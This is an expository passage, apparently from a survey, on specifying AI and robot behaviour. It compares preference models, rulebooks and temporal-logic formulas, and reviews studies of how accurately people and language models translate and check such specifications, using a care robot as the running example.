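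Some of those reasons appear in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of decision. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. One counted two dependent children the same as one, because the suffering would be enormous in either case. Another looked first at the years of life a patient would gain and considered dependents only if the years were close. Two thought dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. Most participants liked the idea of weighting each feature, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. One chose a patient and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Six were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds about a feature while explaining it.

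People's accounts of their reasoning may not match how they actually decide, and some participants mixed up their own strategy with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. Still, few of these accounts fit a weighted sum. Active learning, which picks each comparison to be as informative as possible given the answers so far, may not help either. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on simulated people. When preferences changed drastically and there were many features, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because it relied on outdated answers. It also lost its advantage when the simulated people decided in ways far from anything the fitted model could represent. It did help when preferences changed only slightly and the model was suitable.

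### Preferences built from reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers should expect such answers, because preferences are not the basis of human values. A preference only ranks two options. People construct it from their reasons, which involve concepts much more specific than "better", such as health, honesty or independence. People can sometimes trade these values off, but sometimes their reasons don't settle which option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom.

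Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some pairs of options unranked. For the undecided resident, A does better on safety and C on independence, and the resident can't combine these evaluations into a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. On that view, the robot's designers should ask what a good carer would do for someone who can't decide.

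Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making values such as safety and independence inputs to a utility function, because this assumes people always have a rate of exchange between their values, and because the function wouldn't record their reasons for that rate. The robot still has to do something when the resident falls, and its behaviour will amount to a ranking of A and C. But leaving A and C unranked in the specification lets reviewers see that someone else chose the default, while writing u(A) = 0.51 and u(C) = 0.50 appears to record the resident's own view.

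The best-known objection is that people with gaps in their preferences can be led into a loss. Suppose the resident has A+ and a salesman offers him C in exchange. He has no preference between them, so he may accept. If the salesman then offers A for C, he may accept again and end up with A, which he considers worse than the A+ he started with. He can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one he has already given up. To do this he has to remember his past options, so a robot acting for him would need a memory that an ordinary Markov reward doesn't provide.

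These arguments show that someone can reasonably have gaps in their preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do. They also concede that a bare list of a person's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about new options. A usable alternative to reward functions has to be compact too.

### Sets of utility functions

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that does not require completeness. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet the other conditions, a set of utility functions represents them. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

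In the earlier choice between C for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability p and A otherwise, suppose the robot's user takes C when p is below 0.3, takes the lottery when p is above 0.8, and can't decide in between. The designers keep u(B) = 1 and u(A) = 0, and use a set of utility functions in which u(C) takes every value from 0.3 to 0.8. If a fault makes B behave like A on half the robots, B's expected utility is 0.5. C has higher utility than the faulty B under some functions in the set and lower utility under others, so the specification leaves the choice open, as the user did when p was 0.5.

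A program can compare these two options by checking only the ends of the range. Planning over many steps takes more computation, because the planner has to keep every policy that no other policy beats under all the functions, and the number of such policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. The user still has to answer questions about lotteries, but now she has to give two boundaries instead of one point of indifference, and she may be no surer that her indecision starts at exactly 0.3 than she was about C.

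### Conditional preferences

Participants who cared about dependents only when a patient was young expressed a conditional preference. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores such preferences as statements that each apply when everything else is equal. Suppose the user prefers that the robot call her daughter rather than an ambulance, and that it wait four minutes rather than call at once. She also wants the front door locked if her daughter is coming, because her daughter has a key, and unlocked if an ambulance is coming. The designers can enter these preferences almost as she states them, with no numbers other than the four minutes.

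A CP-net ranks one option above another if a chain of single changes leads from the second to the first, and each change is an improvement according to one of the user's statements. Ringing the daughter after four minutes with the door locked ranks highest. But no chain connects ringing the daughter at once with calling an ambulance after four minutes, since each is better in one respect. The CP-net leaves that pair unranked, even if the user would find the choice easy. She may care much more about who comes than about a four-minute wait, but the basic language can't record that.

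Finding the best option is quick if the conditions don't run in a circle, because a program can settle one feature at a time. But comparing two arbitrary options is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The user also has to rank each feature's possible values in every circumstance that affects it, and the designers have to choose the features beforehand. The statements rank only definite outcomes, so they don't show how to weigh a 1 per cent risk of mishearing her.

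### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a language that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used for its cars. Each rule scores a possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some unranked relative to each other. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, the other violates some higher-priority rule more.

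In one example, a car approaches an obstacle. It can stay blocked behind it, squeeze past within its lane, or leave the lane by a shorter or a longer path. The rule to get past has the highest priority, and the rule to take a short route has the lowest. Two rules rank between them, keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in lane, and neither has priority over the other. Every way past is therefore better than staying blocked, and the shorter path outside the lane is better than the longer one. Squeezing past is not comparable with either path outside the lane.

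Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because they let engineers settle details that nobody cares about. But a priority between two rules may also be missing because people care a great deal and couldn't agree, and the rulebook would look the same either way. The car's planner needs a complete order, so developers resolve the remaining ambiguities before the car drives. The car leaves its lane if they put clearance first and squeezes past if they put the lane first. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations, based on public discussion, set the main priorities, but the developers' additions could still decide what happens at this obstacle.

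Comparing two courses of events takes little computation, since a program only has to go through the rules, though the paper leaves efficient planning aside. The scores are numbers, but within a rule only their order matters, so nobody has to state how many metres of clearance are worth one second outside the lane. Weights can return if engineers merge two equally ranked rules into one, for example by adding their scores. Where one rule ranks above another, the priority is strict, as in a lexicographic order.

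*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared human judgments of driving with a 14-rule rulebook that experts had written without seeing any of the data. The 65 annotators, all with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience, watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same traffic situation in two ways, and picked the more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned these judgments into one correct answer per pair.

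The rulebook left 118 pairs, or 7 per cent, unranked and gave the correct answer on 78.9 per cent of the rest. The median annotator agreed with the correct answers 84.1 per cent of the time, helped by having voted on them. The rulebook's score is good for rules that nobody had fitted to the data. At least nine in ten annotators agreed on only about 45 per cent of the pairs.

The study is less informative about whether the experts' rules left the right pairs unranked. Most of the unranked pairs involved a trade-off between leaving space on the left and on the right, and the experts had given neither rule priority. In one such pair, 11 of 14 annotators preferred the same video, so the crowd largely agreed where the rules gave no ranking. It would be harder to detect the reverse error, in which the rules rank a pair that people would leave unranked, because the annotators had to pick a video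 and the Bradley-Terry fit then ranked every pair.

### Several formulas at once

Designers may also have a sentence that they could translate in several ways. The roboticist Ankit Shah and colleagues developed a method for planning with a probability distribution over temporal-logic formulas, which they infer from demonstrations of tasks such as laying a table. Suppose the designers consider three readings of "Don't call anyone over my head unless it's serious" for the case where the user has fallen and doesn't answer:

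- Never call without consent (probability 0.40).
- Call within four minutes (0.35).
- Call within ten minutes (0.25).

If the robot follows the most probable formula, it never calls. If it satisfies as many formulas as possible, or minimises the total probability of the formulas it violates, it calls within four minutes, which satisfies the other two formulas. Shah and colleagues offer these three criteria and a fourth, which leaves out the least probable formulas up to a total probability set by the designer. The choice of criterion determines whether help comes in this case, but the user's sentence doesn't indicate which one to use.

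To plan this way, the robot has to track its progress on every formula at once. Ten formulas with three stages each can have up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of stages, though many may never occur. Someone also has to supply the probabilities, or a starting assumption from which to infer them. The method assumes that one of the formulas is what the user wants, so it suits a designer who is unsure what she meant, but not the resident who hasn't decided between A and C. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 would misdescribe him, because he has no answer yet for more data to reveal.

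### Penalties for second-best plans

When a robot can't do everything a formula requires, it needs a record of what its user would accept instead. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) lets the user list acceptable changes to the task, each with a penalty. In its example, a robot has to pick up bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If it can't, it may get the bread from a bakery (penalty 5), get the ice cream from the nearest shop (7), or leave out the ice cream (12).

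The order is easy to understand, but the planner uses the numbers. It minimises the length of the route plus λ times the penalties, and somebody has to choose the weight λ. Going to the shop instead of leaving out the ice cream lowers the penalty by 5, so the robot will accept a detour of up to 5 units of distance with λ = 1, and up to 10 with λ = 2. A user who meant only "try the shop before you give up" specified no distance. The penalties for bakery bread and shop ice cream add up to 12, the same as the penalty for leaving out the ice cream, so the planner treats these outcomes as equally bad even if the user never compared them.

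The search can also take a lot of time and memory. With A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, both grow exponentially with the depth of the search in the worst case. Kamale and colleagues speed up the search by estimating the remaining distance to a finished task, but they give up the guarantee of finding the plan with the lowest total penalty. A user who chose her penalties with care could therefore get a plan that is not quite the best according to those penalties.

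## Turning free text into temporal logic

Before a planner can weigh several temporal-logic formulas or penalize a violation of one, somebody has to write the formulas, usually from a sentence of free text. When the designers asked the care robot's user to explain her ranking, she wrote, "Don't call anyone over my head unless it's serious." An engineer could translate that into at least three formulas, each of which would make the robot behave differently.

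### Three formulas for one sentence

In the formulas below, "call" is true when the robot starts a phone call, "consent" when the user agrees to it, and "serious" while something serious is happening. G means "always", → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

- The standing rule is G(call → (consent ∨ serious)). At every moment, a call requires either her consent or a serious event.
- The lapsing rule is (call → consent) W serious. Calls require her consent until the first serious event, after which anything goes. W stands for "weak until".
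- The rule with a duty is G(call → (consent ∨ serious)) ∧ G(serious → F[0,4] call). It adds to the standing rule that the robot must call within four minutes of a serious event. F[0,4] is STL notation for "at some point in the next four minutes".

Engineers can tell such formulas apart with traces, which list what is true at each moment. Two are enough here. In the first, she chokes at minute 1 and recovers unaided. At minute 60, the robot calls a neighbour about a dripping tap without asking her. In the second, she chokes and the robot never calls anyone.

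| Trace | Standing rule | Lapsing rule | Rule with a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choking at minute 1, call about the tap at minute 60 | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Choking, no call at all | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

An engineer who translates her sentence word for word may well write the lapsing rule, because logicians also call the weak-until operator "unless". Hardly anyone would want that rule here. The same structure would be right for "Don't tell my daughter I fell unless I've told her first", because once the daughter knows, there is no longer a secret to keep.

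The standing rule permits the robot to detect her choking and do nothing. She never said the robot must call in an emergency, though most listeners would assume she wanted it to. The four minutes come from policy B, and her sentence doesn't mention a time.

The choice of "until" operator also matters. Weak until can hold even if nothing serious ever happens. LTL's ordinary "until" requires the event to happen eventually, so the robot would violate a lapsing rule written with it if she stayed healthy for the rest of her life.

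The rule with a duty contains a worse mistake. Because "serious" stays true for as long as she is in danger, the duty starts again at every moment. If she lies injured for an hour, the robot has to start a new call at least every four minutes. If the engineer instead makes "serious" true only at the instant of the fall, the robot has to call at that instant unless she consents, because a moment later the first half of the formula forbids the call that the second half requires. A better formula would start the duty when "serious" changes from false to true, and keep the permission to call for as long as it stays true.

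### What a formula settles

The standing rule and the lapsing rule differ in whether "unless" applies to each call or to the whole prohibition. This is structural ambiguity, where the words of a sentence can be grouped in more than one way. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." If "while avoiding A" applies only to "reach C", a robot may drive through A on its way to B. If it applies to the whole command, the robot must stay out of A whichever goal it chooses.

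The duty to call rests on something she may have taken for granted, and no regrouping of her words produces it. Unstated assumptions about the world often concern timing. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) point out in *LTLGUARD* that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. Other assumptions concern what stays the same. If the user says yes at minute 3 and the robot dials at minute 5, anyone would assume that her yes still stands. But in temporal logic, nothing carries over from one moment to the next unless the formula or the model of the robot specifies that it does.

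Writing the formula removes the structural ambiguity, because the brackets fix the grouping. It makes some assumptions explicit, such as the four minutes, and leaves others hidden, such as how long consent lasts. All three formulas also turn the adjective "serious" into the name of a proposition without defining it. One company could install the standing rule with a test for a heart rate above 120, and another with a test for a fall followed by a minute's silence. Their formulas would be identical, and so would any proof that relied only on the formula.

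### How well people translate

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-year study of how people misunderstand LTL. Before the study, two of the researchers had heard a roboticist introduce the language to a research audience with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the listeners noticed. The team developed a pool of questions in a first round with 90 students, then put the most revealing ones to another 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

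All three groups made more errors translating English into LTL than translating LTL formulas into English. The 57 students got 47 per cent of the translations into LTL wrong, compared with 23 per cent of those into English. The rates were 28 and 15 per cent for the researchers, and 47 and 24 per cent for the 11 students. Greenman and colleagues had picked questions that tripped people up, so the rates probably overstate how often people go wrong on ordinary sentences. On the other hand, the sentences were short and described a panel of coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive, and nobody had to decide what counts as a red light being on.

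The most common error appeared in 64 of 398 answers and was usually a missing "always". Without its G, the standing rule becomes call → (consent ∨ serious), which applies only to the first moment. A robot that makes no call in that moment satisfies the formula, whatever it does afterwards. Other people added an operator, typically an "always" in front of the part before "until". In the lapsing rule, this would give G(call → consent) W serious. Unless the serious event came at the first moment, every call would then require consent for ever, and the exception would never take effect. Some students also assumed that a light stays as it is unless the specification changes it, which is the same kind of assumption as the one about her consent.

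In 19 answers, the formula was correct for a fair reading that Greenman and colleagues had not intended. They meant "Blue will turn on" to require that the blue light be on now or later, but some students wrote formulas that required it to change from off to on. Eighteen of these answers came from the 57 students and make up about 6 points of their 47 per cent. Greenman and colleagues reworded some questions before testing the researchers, who gave only one such answer.

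### How well language models translate

Programs that turn English into LTL often score above 90 per cent on existing benchmarks, as English, Walker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, but those benchmarks seldom test whether a program can connect the words to conditions in a particular setting. Three studies from 2026 report first-attempt success rates between 7 and 83 per cent for general-purpose language models. The lowest rates come from *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), which used 218,871 requirements from thirteen technical fields. Quansah and Bonnah also trained their own system, which first rewrites each requirement in a restricted English that corresponds exactly to LTL ("always, if p, then eventually, q"). A conventional program then converts this into a formula.

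The highest figures come from Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They gave six models 15 freely worded sentences from real requirements documents, along with two worked examples, and collected five translations of each sentence from each model. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, started with randomly generated formulas. They turned the formulas into English by fixed rules, had language models paraphrase the English, and tested whether other models could recover the formulas.

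| Study | System | What counted as correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of three general models | Equivalent to one reference formula | 15.4% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | NeuroNL2LTL | Equivalent to one reference formula | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, abstract propositions | Equivalent to one reference formula | 69.0% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, instructions for a robot | Equivalent to one reference formula | 48.4% |
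| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2, first attempt | Faithful to the sentence, in the researchers' judgment | 83% |

Part of the gap comes from the age of the models. Quansah and Bonnah compared their system with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024. About a fifth of Claude's formulas were not valid LTL, even with five examples in the prompt. Newcomb and Ochoa used models at least a generation newer and found syntax errors in only 2 of 450 formulas.

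The tasks also differed. Quansah and Bonnah supplied definitions of the propositions, and the older models often used names that did not match or invented their own propositions. Newcomb and Ochoa let each model define its own propositions, so there were no supplied names to get wrong. They also used only 15 sentences, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points, and they chose the sentences and graded the formulas themselves.

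Scoring explains less of the difference than one might expect. A test with a single reference formula counts every other fair reading as an error. Andresel and colleagues scored their own program both ways on 36 difficult sentences. It got 50.0 per cent when only an expert's reading counted, and 63.9 per cent when they also accepted plausible alternatives, so 5 of its 18 errors were fair readings. Bayat and colleagues found that the English was sometimes at fault. They reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, and ended up rewriting 29.3 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised average scores by 9 to 11 points. (Since they reviewed only the failures, the scores were bound to rise.)

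Effects of this size cannot explain the gap between 28 and 83 per cent. Newer models also scored far higher than older ones under equally strict scoring, although on different sentences. Better models and easier material therefore probably explain most of the gap, but only testing the same models on the same sentences could show how much each contributes. Models have improved further since these studies. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested.

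Some researchers replace the reference formula with an AI judge, which causes other problems. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), Aruta, Improta and colleagues translated sentences into a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. One of their examples, "Every agent can prevent a breach", could refer to one particular breach or to a different breach for each agent, and their dataset stores two formulas when a sentence has two acceptable readings. The judge that agreed most closely with human experts scored their best systems at 0.84 and 0.86 out of 1. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases of the reference formula.

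### Errors that look correct

A program can check a formula for some faults without knowing what the user meant. Quansah and Bonnah's system rejects contradictions, which no behaviour can satisfy, and tautologies, which every behaviour satisfies. Together with a syntax check, these checks caught 28.4 per cent of its errors. The other 71.6 per cent were formulas that looked sensible but differed in meaning from the reference formula. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of these by hand and found that the grouping was wrong in 41, as when (p U q) → r takes the place of p U (q → r). In another 28, "until" was confused with weak until or a related operator. Either mistake could turn one reading of the user's sentence into another.

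The six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested had particular trouble with exceptions. They did worst on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two conditions, translating it correctly in only 5 of 30 attempts. A typical formula permitted override if neither condition held. When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true, so the formula doesn't forbid override in the cases where the requirement does. The same mistake with the user's sentence would give "always, if it's serious, the robot may call", which includes her exception but omits her prohibition.

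The next worst result, 8 correct attempts out of 30, was for a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. Many formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. This sentence and the previous one are short, but a longer one about repeating a failed set-up until one of several things happened caused no trouble, because its words correspond closely to LTL operators.

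Models also have to connect the words to conditions the robot can detect. English and colleagues tested this step separately. In their warehouse, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock). The best system translated every sentence in their three new datasets correctly when they marked the relevant phrases in advance, but accuracy fell to between 46 and 60 per cent when a program had to find the phrases and match them to the conditions. Those tests used small or older models, but Claude Opus 4.7's drop from 69 to 48 per cent in the table has a similar cause.

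Even so, the warehouse task is easier than the designers' task. Every condition in the warehouse task is already defined, and one of them is the right answer, whereas the robot has no predefined condition for "serious".

### Keeping or resolving several readings

Most translation programs return a single formula, even when a sentence has several plausible translations. Andresel and colleagues list ambiguous sentences from their own tests. "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" could mean reaching one once, or doing so again and again forever. "After p, always q" could require q from the same moment as p or from the next one. In "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the condition could be that at least one of a and b is false, or that both are. If the user said, "Whenever Anna and Tom aren't home, ring the warden", the correct formula would depend on whether the robot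 should ring when only Anna is out.

Their program chooses between such readings partly by looking up similar sentences in a library of solved examples and showing them to the language model. When the library contained a near-copy of the sentence about a and b, the program followed the stored reading. Without the near-copy, it produced the other reading. When the researchers changed the stored formula, the new translation changed to match. This helps an engineering team that wants a phrase to mean the same thing every time. But a reading that someone chose for one user could also determine how the program translates another user's sentence, and neither that user nor the designers would be likely to notice.

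Fushimi and colleagues built a parser that keeps the alternative readings of an ambiguous command. It finds up to 40 ways to group the command's words, builds an STL formula from each with fixed templates, merges formulas that are the same, and scores those that remain. On twelve test sentences, it returned exactly the readings the researchers had identified by hand, with a single formula for each of the seven unambiguous sentences. When asked to list the readings of the other five, ChatGPT found 11 out of 14. The twelve sentences were the kinds the templates were written for, so the perfect result mainly shows that the method works as designed.

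The parser's scores could supply the probabilities needed to plan with several formulas, but they measure how well each grouping fits its model of English. For a command to reach B and then C "while avoiding A", the parser gave 99 per cent to the reading in which the robot avoids A only between B and C. If the user wanted the robot to avoid A throughout, the reading she intended got 1 per cent. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing users the path that each formula would produce and letting them choose. Their parser can't yet deal properly with commands that, like this one, leave the timing unstated.

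Another approach is to ask the user about unclear requirements before translating them. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vagueness, where a time, number or condition is missing, from ambiguity, where a sentence has two or more plausible readings. The program first looks for vagueness, asks the user about it, and rewrites the requirement with the answer, repeating this until it finds no more gaps. It then does the same for ambiguity. It detected these faults with an average accuracy of 90.9 per cent, and human evaluators judged that it had clarified 93.8 per cent of the defective requirements.

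A clear requirement can still produce a bad formula. In the paper's main example, one signal has to decrease for 30 seconds if another exceeds 0.2. When prompted for details, the user specifies that the decrease is 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when the other signal first exceeds 0.2. The rewritten requirement includes both answers, but the final formula includes neither. It requires the signal to stay below 0.5 rather than fall by 0.5, and it counts the 30 seconds from the start of the run.

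The user may also have no answer to such questions. The program would probably treat "serious" as a missing number. If it asked her for the heart rate above which the robot should call, she might name a figure to be helpful. The formula would then contain a threshold she had never used to judge what was serious, and the record would list her as its source.

### Restricted English

Engineers in industry often avoid free text. NASA's FRET, an open-source tool, accepts requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH, in which every sentence has the same slots in the same order: scope, condition, component, "shall", timing and response. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) describes how FRET automatically translates each sentence into temporal logic and displays a diagram of its meaning. The translation follows fixed rules,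 so the same sentence always gives the same formula.

The three readings of the user's sentence would look different in this format. The standing rule would roughly require the robot to always satisfy "if call, then consent or serious". The lapsing rule would have "before the first serious event" in the scope slot. The duty would be a second requirement, with the start of a serious event as its condition and "within 4 minutes" as its timing. An engineer filling in the slots therefore has to decide where "unless" belongs, and sees that the user's sentence gives no timing.

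The engineers who used FRET for the engine controller report, from their own experience and not from a test, that it let formal-methods specialists and requirements engineers work together "without a steep learning curve for either team". Newcomb and Ochoa object that engineers need training to write such sentences and to understand the resulting formulas. Software can convert some existing requirements without a rewrite. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, cite a program called Req2Spec that formalised 71 per cent of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch.

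The engine project shows how much a short list of requirements can leave out. The controller monitors a civilian aircraft's turbofan engine and has to keep it within safe limits even when sensors fail. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases that described the required behaviour in more detail. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that the engineers ended up with 42 formal requirements. They used FRET during their discussions with the partner, so they could ask people who knew the engine about any gaps.

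The engineers could work from the partner's test cases when a sentence was too general. The user's sentence came with no test cases, but the designers could collect some by asking her about a broken hip with a steady pulse, a groan instead of an answer, or a fall while her daughter is on her way. Her one line would then probably grow, as the partner's 14 did.

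## Whether people can check a formal specification

A bad translation does little harm if the care robot's user can spot it and object. Engineers use "validation" to mean checking that a specification matches what people meant, and "verification" to mean checking that a system satisfies its specification. Software can do much of the verification, but Lahiri points out that only the user can settle whether the specification is correct.

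### Reading the formula

Researchers often recommend temporal logic partly because people can supposedly read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors. They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

The study used a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification that limited the routes blue could take, and had to decide whether blue would win on every permitted route. There were three possible answers: yes; no, because blue could lose; and no, because no route met the specification. The specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented text with English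 words in place of the symbols, or as a decision tree.

Participants got 45 per cent right on average. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards "yes", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. The robot's user could make the same mistake with the lapsing rule, under which calls need her consent only until the first serious event. If she imagined only the robot phoning for help while she choked, the rule would seem fine.

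The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Participants who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. That is a small group, but a company would probably ask people like them to approve a specification, and it could not use their confidence to decide which judgments to check again.

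Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a single robot, which had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red piece. This time the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". One group only had to answer, while the other two first had to draw routes that met the specification, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

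After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, the group that only answered was right 62 per cent of the time. Those who drew routes scored 66 per cent, and those whose routes the software checked scored 67 per cent. The differences were not significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. With at most 15 people left in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People had trouble with the formulas, since 34 per cent of the routes they drew without the software's check broke the specification.

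The exercise also had a logical weakness, because three winning routes don't prove that a specification is valid, while a single losing route proves that it is invalid. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this searching and show people edge cases, such as routes that only just satisfy the formula according to its robustness score.

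Both experiments used a game so that every answer would be objectively right or wrong. Hurley and colleagues reason that people who can't check a specification against such a simple goal will probably do worse with a vaguer one, such as completing a task safely. But the robot's user knows her own wishes better than the participants knew a game they had just learned.

### Paraphrases, examples and counterexamples

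Designers can also show the user something derived from the formula, most simply a paraphrase in ordinary English. A program can produce one by fixed rules, but the result will resemble the English text that didn't help Siu and colleagues' participants. A language model writes more naturally, but its paraphrase can hide a mistake in its own translation. Suppose a model has translated "Don't call anyone over my head unless it's serious" into the lapsing rule. If the designers ask the same model to explain the formula, its paraphrase may be "The robot won't call without your consent unless something serious happens." The user will approve, because this repeats her own sentence with the same ambiguity. A more useful paraphrase would be "After your first emergency, the robot may call anyone at any time," which the designers are more likely to get from a model that hasn't seen her sentence.

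Another option is to show the user examples of behaviour. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger, which generates example signals from a formula so that its author can compare them with what he intended. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations, and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. When a system fails to meet its specification, a verifier can also often return a counterexample, a course of events in which the system breaks the formula. The formula is too strict if the user sees nothing wrong with those events, and too loose if she objects to events that satisfy it.

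The most informative example is one on which two candidate formulas disagree. Suppose the designers can't decide between the lapsing rule and the standing rule, under which every call needs either her consent or a serious event. The lapsing rule permits everything the standing rule permits, so a program only has to search for behaviour that the lapsing rule allows and the standing rule forbids. The earlier dripping-tap trace is one example, which the designers can present as a story: "You choke at breakfast and recover. An hour later, the robot phones a neighbour about a dripping tap without asking you. Is that all right?" If she says no, the designers can reject the lapsing rule without her having to read a formula.

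However, someone has to turn the trace into a story, and the details they choose can change the user's answer. Suppose the robot instead phones her daughter to say that her mother has choked. The user may accept this, which would eliminate the standing rule. Both stories have the same trace, because the formulas record only that the robot makes a call, not whom it phones or why. If she accepts one story and rejects the other, no formula built from "call", "consent" and "serious" can match her answers. The designers would discover this only if they happened to tell her both stories.

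### Tests for code

The best evidence that such questions help comes from programming. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that asks programmers about examples before it gives them code. Lahiri illustrates it with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists."

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
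2. TiCoder runs the programs on the tests and ranks the tests, favouring inputs on which the programs disagree.
3. It shows the user the top test. For the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the test might expect the answer 2, 2.
4. The user answers that the test is right, wrong or undefined, which means that the program was never supposed to handle such an input. In one version, she can also supply the correct output.
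5. TiCoder discards or demotes the programs that conflict with her answer, and then asks about another test if necessary.

In Lahiri's example, the user rejects the answer 2, 2, so TiCoder removes the programs that keep duplicates. The tests she approves stay with the code and can catch later changes that break it.

In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder helped them correctly judge 84 per cent of AI-written code, up from 40 per cent, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the effect was large. Users may need to answer only a few questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that TiCoder reached a test consistent with the user's intent after an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on another.

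Developers have an advantage over the robot's user because they can usually work out the correct output for two short lists, whereas she would have to predict how she would feel about a phone call after choking.

### How many questions it takes

People with no training can answer similar questions about linear temporal logic (LTL). *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PICK, which starts with several candidate formulas from a language model. It repeatedly takes two formulas, finds traces that satisfy one but not the other, and asks a person to accept or reject the traces. If no candidate survives, PICK reports a problem instead of returning the least bad formula. In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 classifications when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine. The candidates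 in the study were people's answers from the researchers' earlier studies of LTL errors, so they included realistic mistakes.

A program can also search a much larger set of formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that generates every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far, then asks about traces that one of these formulas accepts and another rejects. In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The program's current formula allows two pickups in a row, but another candidate doesn't. When the user rejects a trace with two pickups and one delivery, the program switches to the other candidate. It finds the right formula after 16 answers if the user also gives it the hint that every pickup needs a delivery, and after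 20 without the hint.

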